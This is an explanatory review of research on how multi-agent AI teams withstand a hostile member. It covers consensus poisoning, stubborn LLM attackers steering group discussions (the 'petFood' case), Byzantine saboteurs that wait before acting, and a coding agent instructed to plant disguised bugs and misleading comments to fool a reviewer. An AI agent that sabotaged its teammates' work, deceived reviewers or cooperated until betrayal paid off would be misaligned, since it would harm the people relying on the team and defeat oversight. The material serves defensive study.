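Teams that cooperated well also tended to be robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A high score in normal operation is therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle a serious attack.

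Teams that coped well with bad actions did not reliably cope with bad observations or a changed environment. Robustness to mild noise across the whole team was also a poor predictor of robustness to a stronger attack on one agent. Li and colleagues use this to explain why M3DDPG, which prepares agents for small deviations by every agent, fails against one thoroughly hostile teammate.

In its 2023 tests, the belief-based method held up against noisy observations without being trained for them, but Li and colleagues cite it as an example of a method still vulnerable to such noise.

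The study measured correlations between scores, mostly for teams that had never trained against an attacker. Its single-agent attacks were also fairly mild. Those that targeted an agent's actions gave the harmful policy a weight of only 20% in that agent's behaviour. A fully hostile member could do more damage, and the ranking of teams might change.

Training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. Several common practices reduced robustness on average, including having all agents share one network. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed, although sharing still helped teams of identical agents. Making the critic, the network that estimates value, learn faster improved robustness, as did saving the version of a team with the best combined scores instead of the last version.

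With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose settings that scored well on the same measures. Even so, a comparison between two defences means little unless both teams were tuned equally carefully.

### One member can steer a shared value estimate

So far, the hostile member has done harm mainly through its actions. In some teams, agents also exchange value estimates while they learn, and the hostile member can do harm through these too. Each agent sees only its own reward, but the goal is to maximise the team's average. Every agent therefore estimates the team's reward and future value, sends these estimates to its neighbours, and averages them with the ones it receives, without a central server.

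*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves that one selfish agent can make the rest of a consensus-based team learn policies that serve its own goal. The selfish agent learns from its own reward and ignores its neighbours' estimates, but keeps sending them its own. The other agents' estimates converge to the selfish agent's, even if it sends every neighbour the same estimate.

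A simplified example with five fully connected agents shows why. The honest agents' own rewards average r, but the selfish member always sends z. In each round, the honest agents move their estimate x a fraction α of the way towards their own rewards, and then average all five values. The estimate settles at

$$x=\frac{z+4\alpha r}{1+4\alpha}.$$

If r = 2 and z = 10, the honest agents end up at 8.7 when α = 0.05, and at 9.7 when α = 0.01. The convergence proofs for these methods require α to shrink towards zero. As it does, x approaches 10, because the honest agents gradually stop learning from their own experience but keep averaging in the selfish member's value.

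In a test, five agents had to reach different target cells on a 6-by-6 grid. All five learned to do so when there was no attacker, but when there was one, only the attacker reached its target.

### Trimming the estimates

A natural defence is to replace the average of each parameter with a trimmed mean, as in federated learning. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the trimmed mean keeps the estimates bounded but can still mislead the team.

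In one example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state, and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the average reward with two parameters, a base value for the first state, which should be 2, and a change for the second, which should be −4. A liar always sends 5 and −10. Trimming removes the liar's 5, but it also removes the lowest honest base value each time, so the base value drifts upwards. The agents' estimate for the first state ends up above 3, which is more than any honest agent received.

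Figura, Lin and colleagues therefore have each agent calculate a single number from each neighbour's message, roughly how far the neighbour's latest reward was from its estimate, and trim these numbers instead. A hostile neighbour can influence only this one number, however many parameters it sends.

The honest agents' policies then provably settle near a local optimum. The proof for simple linear estimates requires that no honest agent has more than f hostile neighbours, that the network is (2f + 1)-robust, and that the hostile agents' own policies eventually stop changing. With one hostile member, the network must be 3-robust, so a fully connected team needs at least five agents, because four form only a 2-robust network.

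A team with a compromised member may at best get close to an optimal policy. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier work has shown that agents generally cannot learn optimal policies when some members are Byzantine. When rewards are private, part of the difficulty is that nobody can tell a false report from the report of an honest agent with unusual rewards. Federated learning has the same problem with honest participants whose data is unusual. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) proves convergence to the optimal values, but only for attackers that tamper with communication links, a more limited threat than a compromised member.

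### A saboteur that waits

Even perfect message filtering would not stop a hostile member from taking harmful actions. Sun and Wang (2026) study such actions in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. In their model, a central planner assigns every member an action, but compromised members can secretly do something else. The planner observes the resulting state and reward, but not who disobeyed or what they did.

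The planner wants a plan that would hold up against the worst sabotage. Its total shortfall from the best such plan is

$$\text{security regret}=\text{return regret}+\text{response gap}.$$

Return regret compares the best return any plan can guarantee with what the team earned. The response gap is the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned under the worst sabotage.

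With the earlier payoffs, these measures can differ widely. Suppose the partner is hostile but cooperates for now, so relying on it earns 10 in every episode. Working alone gives the best guaranteed return, 4, while relying on the partner guarantees only −10. The security regret is 4 − (−10) = 14 per episode. The return regret is 4 − 10 = −6, so the team seems to be doing better than it needs to, and the response gap is 10 − (−10) = 20. If the partner were honest, the planner would see exactly the same results, and relying on it would be right.

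Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this problem. They construct two situations that produce identical observations, and any method will, in at least one of them, have a security regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A team therefore cannot rely on a long record of good behaviour to rule out a member that might be waiting to turn hostile. The same limit applies to a misaligned AI agent that cooperates until sabotage becomes worthwhile, if its teammates can judge it only by results.

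The planner can still learn to do well against the sabotage that actually occurs. Sun and Wang describe a method that never needs to identify the saboteur. Its return regret over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. Five members with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which makes the bound about 316 times as large as it would be with one joint action.

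## Why can one stubborn member sway a whole discussion?

A stubborn member can sway a discussion because the others keep moving towards its view while it never moves towards theirs. In an example from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), six agents running on Gemini 3 Flash had to choose a software tool for sending a text message. The five honest agents started with the right answer, "SMS_v2". The sixth, the attacker, could talk only to the agent at the hub, and it insisted that this name was a distraction and that the right tool was "petFood". The hub agent switched to "petFood" after one round, and the other four honest agents switched after two. All six still agreed on "petFood" in the tenth and last round.

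### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Abedini and colleagues explain such cascades with a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their opinions. Member i's opinion b_i is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After every round, it becomes

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\,b_i(t)+(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t).$$

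The three terms stand for three pulls on the member:

- Its first opinion, s_i, which it formed before hearing from anyone. The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, measures its attachment to that opinion.
- Its current opinion, b_i(t). Of the weight that the first opinion leaves over, the member keeps a share α_i here.
- Its neighbours' current opinions, averaged with trust weights w_ij that add up to 1.

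Suppose Coder 1 has γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75. Its first opinion then has a weight of 0.2, its current opinion 0.6, and its neighbours' average opinion 0.2. If it first gave version A a 90% chance of being right, now gives it 70%, and its neighbours give it 20% on average, its next opinion is 0.2 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 64%.

The weight on the current opinion only slows the change. Where opinions finally settle depends on the balance between the other two weights, which Abedini and colleagues express as the peer pull:

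$$\psi=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For Coder 1, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, so it ends up halfway between its first opinion and its neighbours' average.

### Why agreeable members give way

A fully agreeable member has γ = 0, so nothing ties it to its first opinion. If all members are like this and trust one another equally, they settle on the average of their first opinions. If one of five members is instead an attacker whose opinion never changes, and the other four still have γ = 0, with α = 0.75 and trust weights of 0.25, each round closes 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the gap between the attacker's opinion and the honest members' average. That average moves almost halfway to the attacker's opinion after ten rounds, and 96% of the way after 50.

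As long as the attacker's messages can reach every honest member, directly or through others, all of them eventually adopt the attacker's view. Giving the attacker a smaller trust weight only delays this. The attacker does not need to be more competent or more trusted than anyone else. The selfish learner in the previous section took over its team's value estimates in much the same way.

Some attachment to the first opinion stops this, because the pull back toward it gets stronger as a member moves away. Suppose the four honest members all have Coder 1's weights and start out certain of the right answer. They settle at a 20% belief in the attacker's answer. At that point, the average of the others' opinions that each member hears is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40%, 20 points above its own opinion, while its first opinion is 20 points below. The two pulls have equal weights, so they cancel out.

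### The attacker's share at a hub, in a full group and at a leaf

Abedini and colleagues measure an attacker's influence by its share of the final opinion, meaning how far the group's final average moves for each point that the attacker's opinion moves. With n members, peer pull ψ, and a trust weight w on the attacker, the shares are

$$r_{\text{hub}}=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\psi,$$

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{w\psi}{1-\psi(1-w)},$$

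$$r_{\text{leaf}}=\frac1n+\frac{w\psi\,\big(1+(n-2)\psi\big)}{n\,\big(1-\psi^2(1-w)\big)}.$$

The first formula is for an attacker at the hub of a star, where the other members, the leaves, can talk only to the hub. The second is for a group in which everyone talks to everyone, and the third for an attacker at one of the leaves. For five members with ψ = 0.5 and w = 0.25:

- Hub: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.
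- Fully connected group: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125/0.625 = 0.36.
- Leaf: 0.2 + 0.3125/4.0625 ≈ 0.28.

The 0.2 in each result is the attacker's own opinion, which counts as one of the five. The attacker's average influence on the honest members alone is 50% when it is the hub, 20% in the full group and about 10% when it is a leaf. The leaves hear only the hub, so they weigh a hub attacker's opinion against no one else's, and w does not appear in the formula for that case. In the full group, honest members also hear one another, which reduces the attacker's influence. A leaf attacker has to persuade the hub first, and the hub passes on a weakened version of the attacker's opinion.

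A hub attacker in this group controls more than half of the final opinion when ψ is above 0.375. In the full group with ψ = 0.5, an attacker needs a trust weight above 0.6 to control a majority. A leaf attacker could not do so even if the hub listened to no other member.

Adding honest members shrinks an ordinary attacker's share towards zero only if the trust weight others give it falls as the group grows. If the weight stays fixed, the share falls at first but then levels off. The table compares equal trust, where w = 1/(n − 1), with a fixed weight of w = 1/4, both at ψ = 0.5.

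| Members | Hub | Full group, equal trust | Full group, w = 0.25 | Leaf, equal trust | Leaf, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

A hub keeps its influence as the group grows because each new leaf also hears only the hub. An attacker elsewhere could keep a fixed share of attention by writing longer or more forceful messages than its teammates. In a full group of 100, it would then have about ten times as much influence as it would under equal trust.

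### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues tested the model with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. Groups of four, six or eight agents, each including one attacker, discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which tool suits a request. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported its probabilities for the five options. The attacker had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut anyone who disagreed.

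The researchers fitted the equation to the reported probabilities afterwards; the agents did not use it to calculate anything. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it explained 77% to 97%. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model.

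These percentages are weaker support for the equation than they appear. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no change over the last three might also have worked well. The prompts also specified how agents should update. Highly agreeable agents were to shift 70–80% when a peer gave any reasoning, and the least agreeable were to keep their probabilities unless a peer proved them wrong. Agents that follow such instructions will fit the equation to some extent, whatever their natural behaviour.

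The predictions about position are a better test because no prompt mentioned them. In groups of six, attacks succeeded most often from the hub and least often from a leaf, as the formulas predict.

The predictions about agreeableness were only partly right. On the common-sense questions, an attacker at the hub turned 31% of correct first answers into wrong ones among moderately agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents, and 99% among highly agreeable ones. But in full groups and in groups with the attacker at a leaf, more agreeable GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini agents were misled less often in all 16 comparisons. For GPT-5 mini in a full group, the share of correct first answers turned wrong on the tool questions fell from 28% to 2%. This is probably partly because agreeable agents also agree with their honest teammates, who supply most of what they hear in these groups, directly or through the hub.

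### Stubborn members correct each other less

Making honest members more stubborn helps them resist a liar, but it also makes them resist a colleague who is right. The table shows the equation's results for five fully connected members with α = 0.75 and equal trust. In the middle column, four honest members are certain of the right answer and face one attacker. In the last column, all five are honest, but one starts out certain of a wrong answer.

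| Attachment to first opinion (γ) | Honest members' final belief in the attacker's answer | Mistaken member's final belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 19% |

At γ = 0.1, the honest members still favour the right answer under attack, and in the other case the mistaken member comes round to it. But the margin is thin. If the attacker gets half of the others' attention instead of a quarter, their belief in its answer rises from 36% to 53%. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer a defence that adjusts the trust weights to reduce the influence of members who answer badly.

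*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) shows the same tension in real discussions, where three agents debated hard mathematics problems. In a team of three Llama-3.1-70B agents, members changed their answers 12% of the time after first reading the others' work. When a GPT-OSS-120B agent replaced one of them, honest members changed their answers 42% of the time if the replacement was honest and 44% if it was hostile. They were about equally open to both replacements, but their final accuracy was 71% with the honest one and 22% with the hostile one, compared with 42% in the original team.

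Telling agents to be more independent does not solve this problem. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave GPT-4o agents this instruction in the 20% of cases where they seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes of answer fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

Stubbornness also helps when there is no attacker. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), language models distort opinions as they pass them on, each in its own way. In groups of easily swayed agents, these distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while agents anchored to their first opinions drifted much less.

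### Trust weights that change during the discussion

The formulas treat w as fixed, but agents seem to reconsider whom to follow on each question. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, which shares two authors with Abedini and colleagues' paper, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the same equation to groups of five and found that the weights varied widely from question to question. Members who were more confident than their teammates gained the most influence. This helps the group if confidence reflects knowledge, but an attacker can fake confidence and may raise its own trust weight by doing so. A designer should therefore not assume equal trust when calculating an attacker's share.

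Bause and colleagues also found that groups consistently reached consensus, even when their first opinions were very different. The equation predicts that members with any real attachment to their first opinions will usually continue to disagree a little. Stubbornness may therefore protect a group less in practice than the equation predicts.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on that protection. In the experiments, 30 agents argued about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Adding attachment to the first opinion barely improved a model based on plain averaging, and the fitted weight of that attachment never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull on all agents towards the same opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, reduced the error in predicting the group's average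 by up to 88%.

The two results may be compatible. Probine and colleagues assigned each agent a starting opinion, whereas Abedini and colleagues' honest agents worked out their own first answers, which probably reflected the language model's biases. Agents that seem to stick to their first answers could then be returning to the answers the model tends to give. If so, honest agents would resist a lie that contradicts their training much more than one that fits it.

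### Tipping points and bad arguments

In a linear model, each additional dissenter has the same effect. Hao and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and varying how many were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three, so the second correct peer added 47 points and the first only 8. The agents could still be averaging beliefs linearly, because an agent that averages probabilities but states only its most probable answer would also switch suddenly. But teams usually act on stated answers, so a lone attacker can seem harmless until it converts one or two members, after which the rest may follow quickly, as in the "petFood" case.

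*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a different tipping point. Agents sometimes hide their disagreement, and then come to believe the answer they stated. In this model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

$$c^*=\frac{r}{r+a},$$

where r is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent and a is the rate at which they come to believe what they have said. If r = 0.1 and a = 0.3, for instance, agents must hide their disagreement less than a quarter of the time. Instructing agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful in the paper's tests. Unlike an instruction to be stubborn, this keeps a correct minority audible without making anyone harder to persuade.

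The Friedkin–Johnsen equation also has no term for the quality of an argument. Hao and colleagues had a peer present the same wrong answer in different ways, using cases they had selected because agents seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time, and 87% when it came with plausible but false reasoning about the question. The same change raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with the bare answer, adding generic text that did nothing to solve the question made GPT-4o more likely to agree and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely.

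An attacker's influence depends on its position, how well it argues, and who is listening. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that stronger models are better at following good arguments, which should help honest members who are right. Yet *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could persuade agents at least as well as coherent reasoning.

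Abedini and colleagues suggest telling agents to think step by step before they accept a peer's claim, but agents may have already accepted it by the time they start writing their reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made small models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer in a debate, it had already settled on the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered without seeing any peers. Much of the reasoning it then wrote seems to have justified a decision it had already made.

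## Which team structures lose least when one member is faulty?

In tests, hierarchies have lost least when one ordinary worker was faulty. Much of this advantage seems to come from having a member who can correct the others' work, because simple chains of agents also lost very little once they had such a member. But a hierarchy offers little protection when the member in charge is faulty.

The agents in the previous section's discussions all answered the same question, but members of most working teams do different jobs. The damage from a faulty member therefore also depends on who receives its work and whether they can change it.

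### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Huang and colleagues compared three structures, using two existing systems for each. In a linear team, work passes one way along a chain. In a flat team, members exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchy, a higher-level member directs or judges the others, who may also exchange messages with each other.

The teams wrote short programs (164 problems), solved arithmetic questions with hidden traps (50), translated ambiguous sentences (100), and judged which of two chatbot answers was better (80). The researchers made one member faulty at a time without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle errors, or corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. The table shows how many points the teams lost on a 100-point scale, averaged over the tasks.

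| Structure | GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | GPT-4o, corrupted messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

A single result, the 37.1-point loss with GPT-4o, greatly raises the average loss for the linear structure. Without it, the average would be 19.3 points, still the largest.

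Code suffered most, with an average loss of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong operator can make a whole program fail its tests, while one badly chosen word barely changes a translation's score. Losses also grew when the faulty member erred more often. With GPT-3.5, the average code score fell from 64.7 to 60.6 when one in five of its messages was corrupted, and to about 39 when all of them were. With every message corrupted, raising the share of bad lines from a fifth to three-fifths lowered the score further, to about 23. With one message in five corrupted, the score levelled off at about 53 as the share of bad lines rose, which the researchers attribute to teammates noticing the more obvious errors and asking for corrections.

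Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the higher-level agent, which receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. In the debate system MAD, for instance, two agents argue and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still receives the other's argument.

### What else differed between the teams

The three averages hide large differences between systems that share a structure. The next table shows the code scores with GPT-3.5 when every message from the faulty member was corrupted.

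| System | Structure | Members | Faulty member | Gives the final answer | Healthy | With fault | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Coder | Tester | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User agent | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | Assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
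| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchy, and MetaGPT, a chain, lost the same number of points, but MetaGPT started with a lower score and so lost a larger share of it. Both flat systems lost more points than MetaGPT. In this test, the hierarchies lost fewer points on average than MetaGPT only because of MAD, which is also a hierarchy.

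For arithmetic, translation and judging, the comparison between linear and flat teams rests on even fewer systems. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so MetaGPT is the only linear team left and Camel the only flat one. The faulty member's share of the work also varies between systems. Camel has only two members, so one faulty agent is half the team. MetaGPT's coder writes the whole program, while a debater in MAD offers one of two competing answers.

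The models are also old. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchy again lost least, but whether the linear or flat team lost more depended on the fault. The linear team lost 61.9 points and the flat team 37.8 with rewritten instructions, compared with 35.1 and 40.2 with corrupted messages.

One test holds the team's size and model constant. Four GPT-3.5 agents answered 50 arithmetic questions, either as a star with one leader and three workers or as a fully connected group. The star's score fell from 36% with no faulty member to 30% and 28% under the two kinds of fault, losses of 6 and 8 points. The connected group's score fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, losses of 8 and 12 points. The differences between the two structures' losses amount to only one question for the first kind of fault and two for the second.

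A good checking tool can matter more than any of these structures. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, so it lost only 0.6 points when the corrupted lines contained syntax errors, while AgentVerse lost 29.3.

### What the 96.4% refers to

Huang and colleagues also tried two ways to correct errors in the more vulnerable structures. The Challenger is an extra passage in each agent's instructions that lets the agent question the work it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows the results for Self-collaboration's code.

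| Condition | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy team | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder with corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract says that these methods recover up to 96.4% of the errors. The figure comes from one cell of this table and measures recovered score, not the share of errors caught:

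$$\frac{75.0-43.3}{76.2-43.3}=\frac{31.7}{32.9}\approx 96.4\%.$$

It therefore applies to one three-agent chain on one task, with one kind of fault and both additions in place. The same calculation gives 93% with corrupted messages.

Even so, the result weakens the case against chains. With both additions, this chain ended at most 2.4 points below its original score with no faulty member, while MAD, without them, lost 8.5 points to corrupted messages. The comparison is not fair because the researchers did not give the hierarchies the same additions, but it suggests that much of a chain's weakness can be repaired without changing its structure.

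### A chain with a fixer at the end

In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) suggest that linear teams looked brittle because no later member could correct the code. To test this, they built a simplified MetaGPT in which a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a reviewer each act once, in that order.

In the basic version, the reviewer writes a report that no agent acts on, so the engineer's code is final. In the other version, if the reviewer reports problems, a sixth agent, the fixer, rewrites the code; otherwise the engineer's code is final. Work flows in one direction in both versions.

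The engineer acted as the saboteur, with instructions to insert bugs that look like honest mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, and to write comments that mislead the reviewer. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and each team attempted the 164 programming problems that Huang and colleagues had used. The table shows how much the saboteur lowered each team's share of solved problems, in percentage points. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

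| Model | Loss without fixer | Loss with reviewer and fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 |

Sabotage changes little in teams of small models, which solve few problems anyway and are poor at planting bugs. Large models can do both well. The 27B Qwen team solved 97.6% of the problems with an honest engineer and 43.9% with a saboteur. A reviewer and fixer with the same skill brought the sabotaged team back to 97.0%. The loss from sabotage generally grows with model size, but Gemma's was larger at 12B than at 27B.

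The last 0.6 points for the 27B Qwen team come from a single problem. The reviewer found the bug in it, but its report happened to contain the phrase that meant "no issues", so the routing code, which searched for that phrase, skipped the fixer.

More seriously, among models with at least 9B parameters, 19 sabotaged programs survived the reviewer and fixer. The reviewer approved seven of them. In 11 others it reported a problem, but the fixer's version still failed. In one approved case, the reviewer wrote out a test with the correct result, but the program would have returned a different one. The reviewer had only read the code, and running it on that input would have exposed the bug.

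McAllister and colleagues tested only chains, so their results don't show that structure is irrelevant. In a sense, the fixer adds some hierarchy to the chain, because it has authority over the engineer's work. The experiment does show that someone other than the saboteur must be able to change the result. In the billing team, the tester sends its list of failures back to the coder who wrote the function, so a compromised Coder 2 could be left to repair its own sabotage. Sending the repair to Coder 1 would be closer to the design that worked.

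There are several reasons not to expect a loss of 0.6 points elsewhere:

- The programs were short, self-contained functions. A subtle bug in a large codebase is probably much harder to spot in one reading.
- The saboteur followed fixed instructions and did not adapt to the reviewer. The instructions also told it that it was helping to test reviewers, which is quite different from having a hostile goal.
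- The reviewer and fixer were always honest. An attacker that controlled the fixer could add a bug after the last check.
- The largest models had 27B parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Nobody knows from these tests whether repair keeps up with sabotage as models grow further.

None of the losses with a fixer was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but this does not show that they were zero. For the 12B Gemma team, sabotage broke 11 problems and accidentally fixed three, a difference that just missed significance even before correction.

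### When the request is harmful and the members are honest

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also compared team structures, but they tested a different threat. They gave honest agents harmful requests from a malicious user and counted how often the team carried them out. Their comparison seems to contradict any simple ranking of structures, but they list adversarial agents inside the team among the threats they did not study.

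In the star, an orchestrator gives instructions to four specialists. In the chain, the specialists work in a fixed order, and in the mesh they pass work freely among themselves. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each team completed.

| Model and task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web browsing | 10 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL, web browsing | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
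| Llama 70B, web browsing | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, web browsing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, web browsing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, writing code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |

The riskiest structure was the star for some models and the mesh for others. But with only 100 browsing requests, the mesh was riskier than the star for Llama by a single request. The task made a clearer difference. With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest structure for browsing but the least risky of the three teams for code.

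Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend on which agents can see the whole request. In the browsing star, a specialist receives only a small step, such as clicking a button, and has little reason to refuse. In the mesh, each agent can see the goal. In the coding chain, a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later members.

This suggests that a hijacked orchestrator might split a harmful goal into steps that honest workers will carry out, though Hagag and colleagues did not test that case. None of this measures how well a team withstands a compromised member.

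### Ordinary errors and lost messages

Teams also differ in how they handle mistakes when no one is attacking. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of structure, model and task. In an independent team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results before combining them.

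The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The current version defines these figures as "trace-level" estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce while they work, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figures are also hard to interpret because the paper counts no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents never coordinate.

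The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often. Kim and colleagues' own estimate of this task-level amplification is about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of coordination, the trace-level figure on its own did not significantly predict team performance.

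Their count of specific mistakes better supports central checking. An orchestrator that compares reports can catch omissions and contradictions. The rate at which agents left out information they had already established was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. The contradiction rates were 9.1% and 16.8%, respectively.

However, central checking doesn't make a hierarchy suitable for every job. Compared with a single agent, centralised teams did 81% better at financial analysis, where members could research different questions at once. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, they did 50% worse.

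Faulty connections can reverse Huang and colleagues' ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between honest agents in almost 16,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, linear teams 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

Most of this reversal comes from how the teams were labeled. The "flat" team was a chain with one extra link that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision, so the evidence arrived even if the ordinary message failed. The hierarchy had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had no other report to compare. When the researchers instead blocked an earlier message, before the evidence reached the extra link, the three structures did about equally well. The scoring also widened the gap, because a right answer could count as a failure if the required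 evidence was missing.

A second route helps when a link breaks or an intermediate member alters the messages it passes on, but not when a worker lies, because the worker can send the same false evidence along both routes. A designer therefore learns little from knowing that a team is "flat" or "hierarchical" without also knowing which messages have a second route and who can check them.

### A faulty worker and a faulty hub

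A hierarchy limits the harm from a faulty worker because the worker's output goes to the hub before any other agent uses it. The hub can compare the output with other workers' answers, reject it, or give the job to another worker. The faulty worker usually cannot persuade the other workers directly, because it has no link to them.

If the hub is faulty, the same arrangement helps the attacker. The hub decides what each worker is told, can discard correct answers, and often makes the final decision. Honest workers have no one else to ask, which is also why an attacker had the most influence at the hub in the previous section's opinion model.

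Huang and colleagues' average loss of 5.5 points covers only faults in lower-ranking members. In MAD they corrupted a debater but never the judge, and in AgentVerse they corrupted the solver. Their smaller tests of higher-ranking members suggest that faults there cause larger losses. In Camel, the code score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user agent, which gives the assistant its instructions. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

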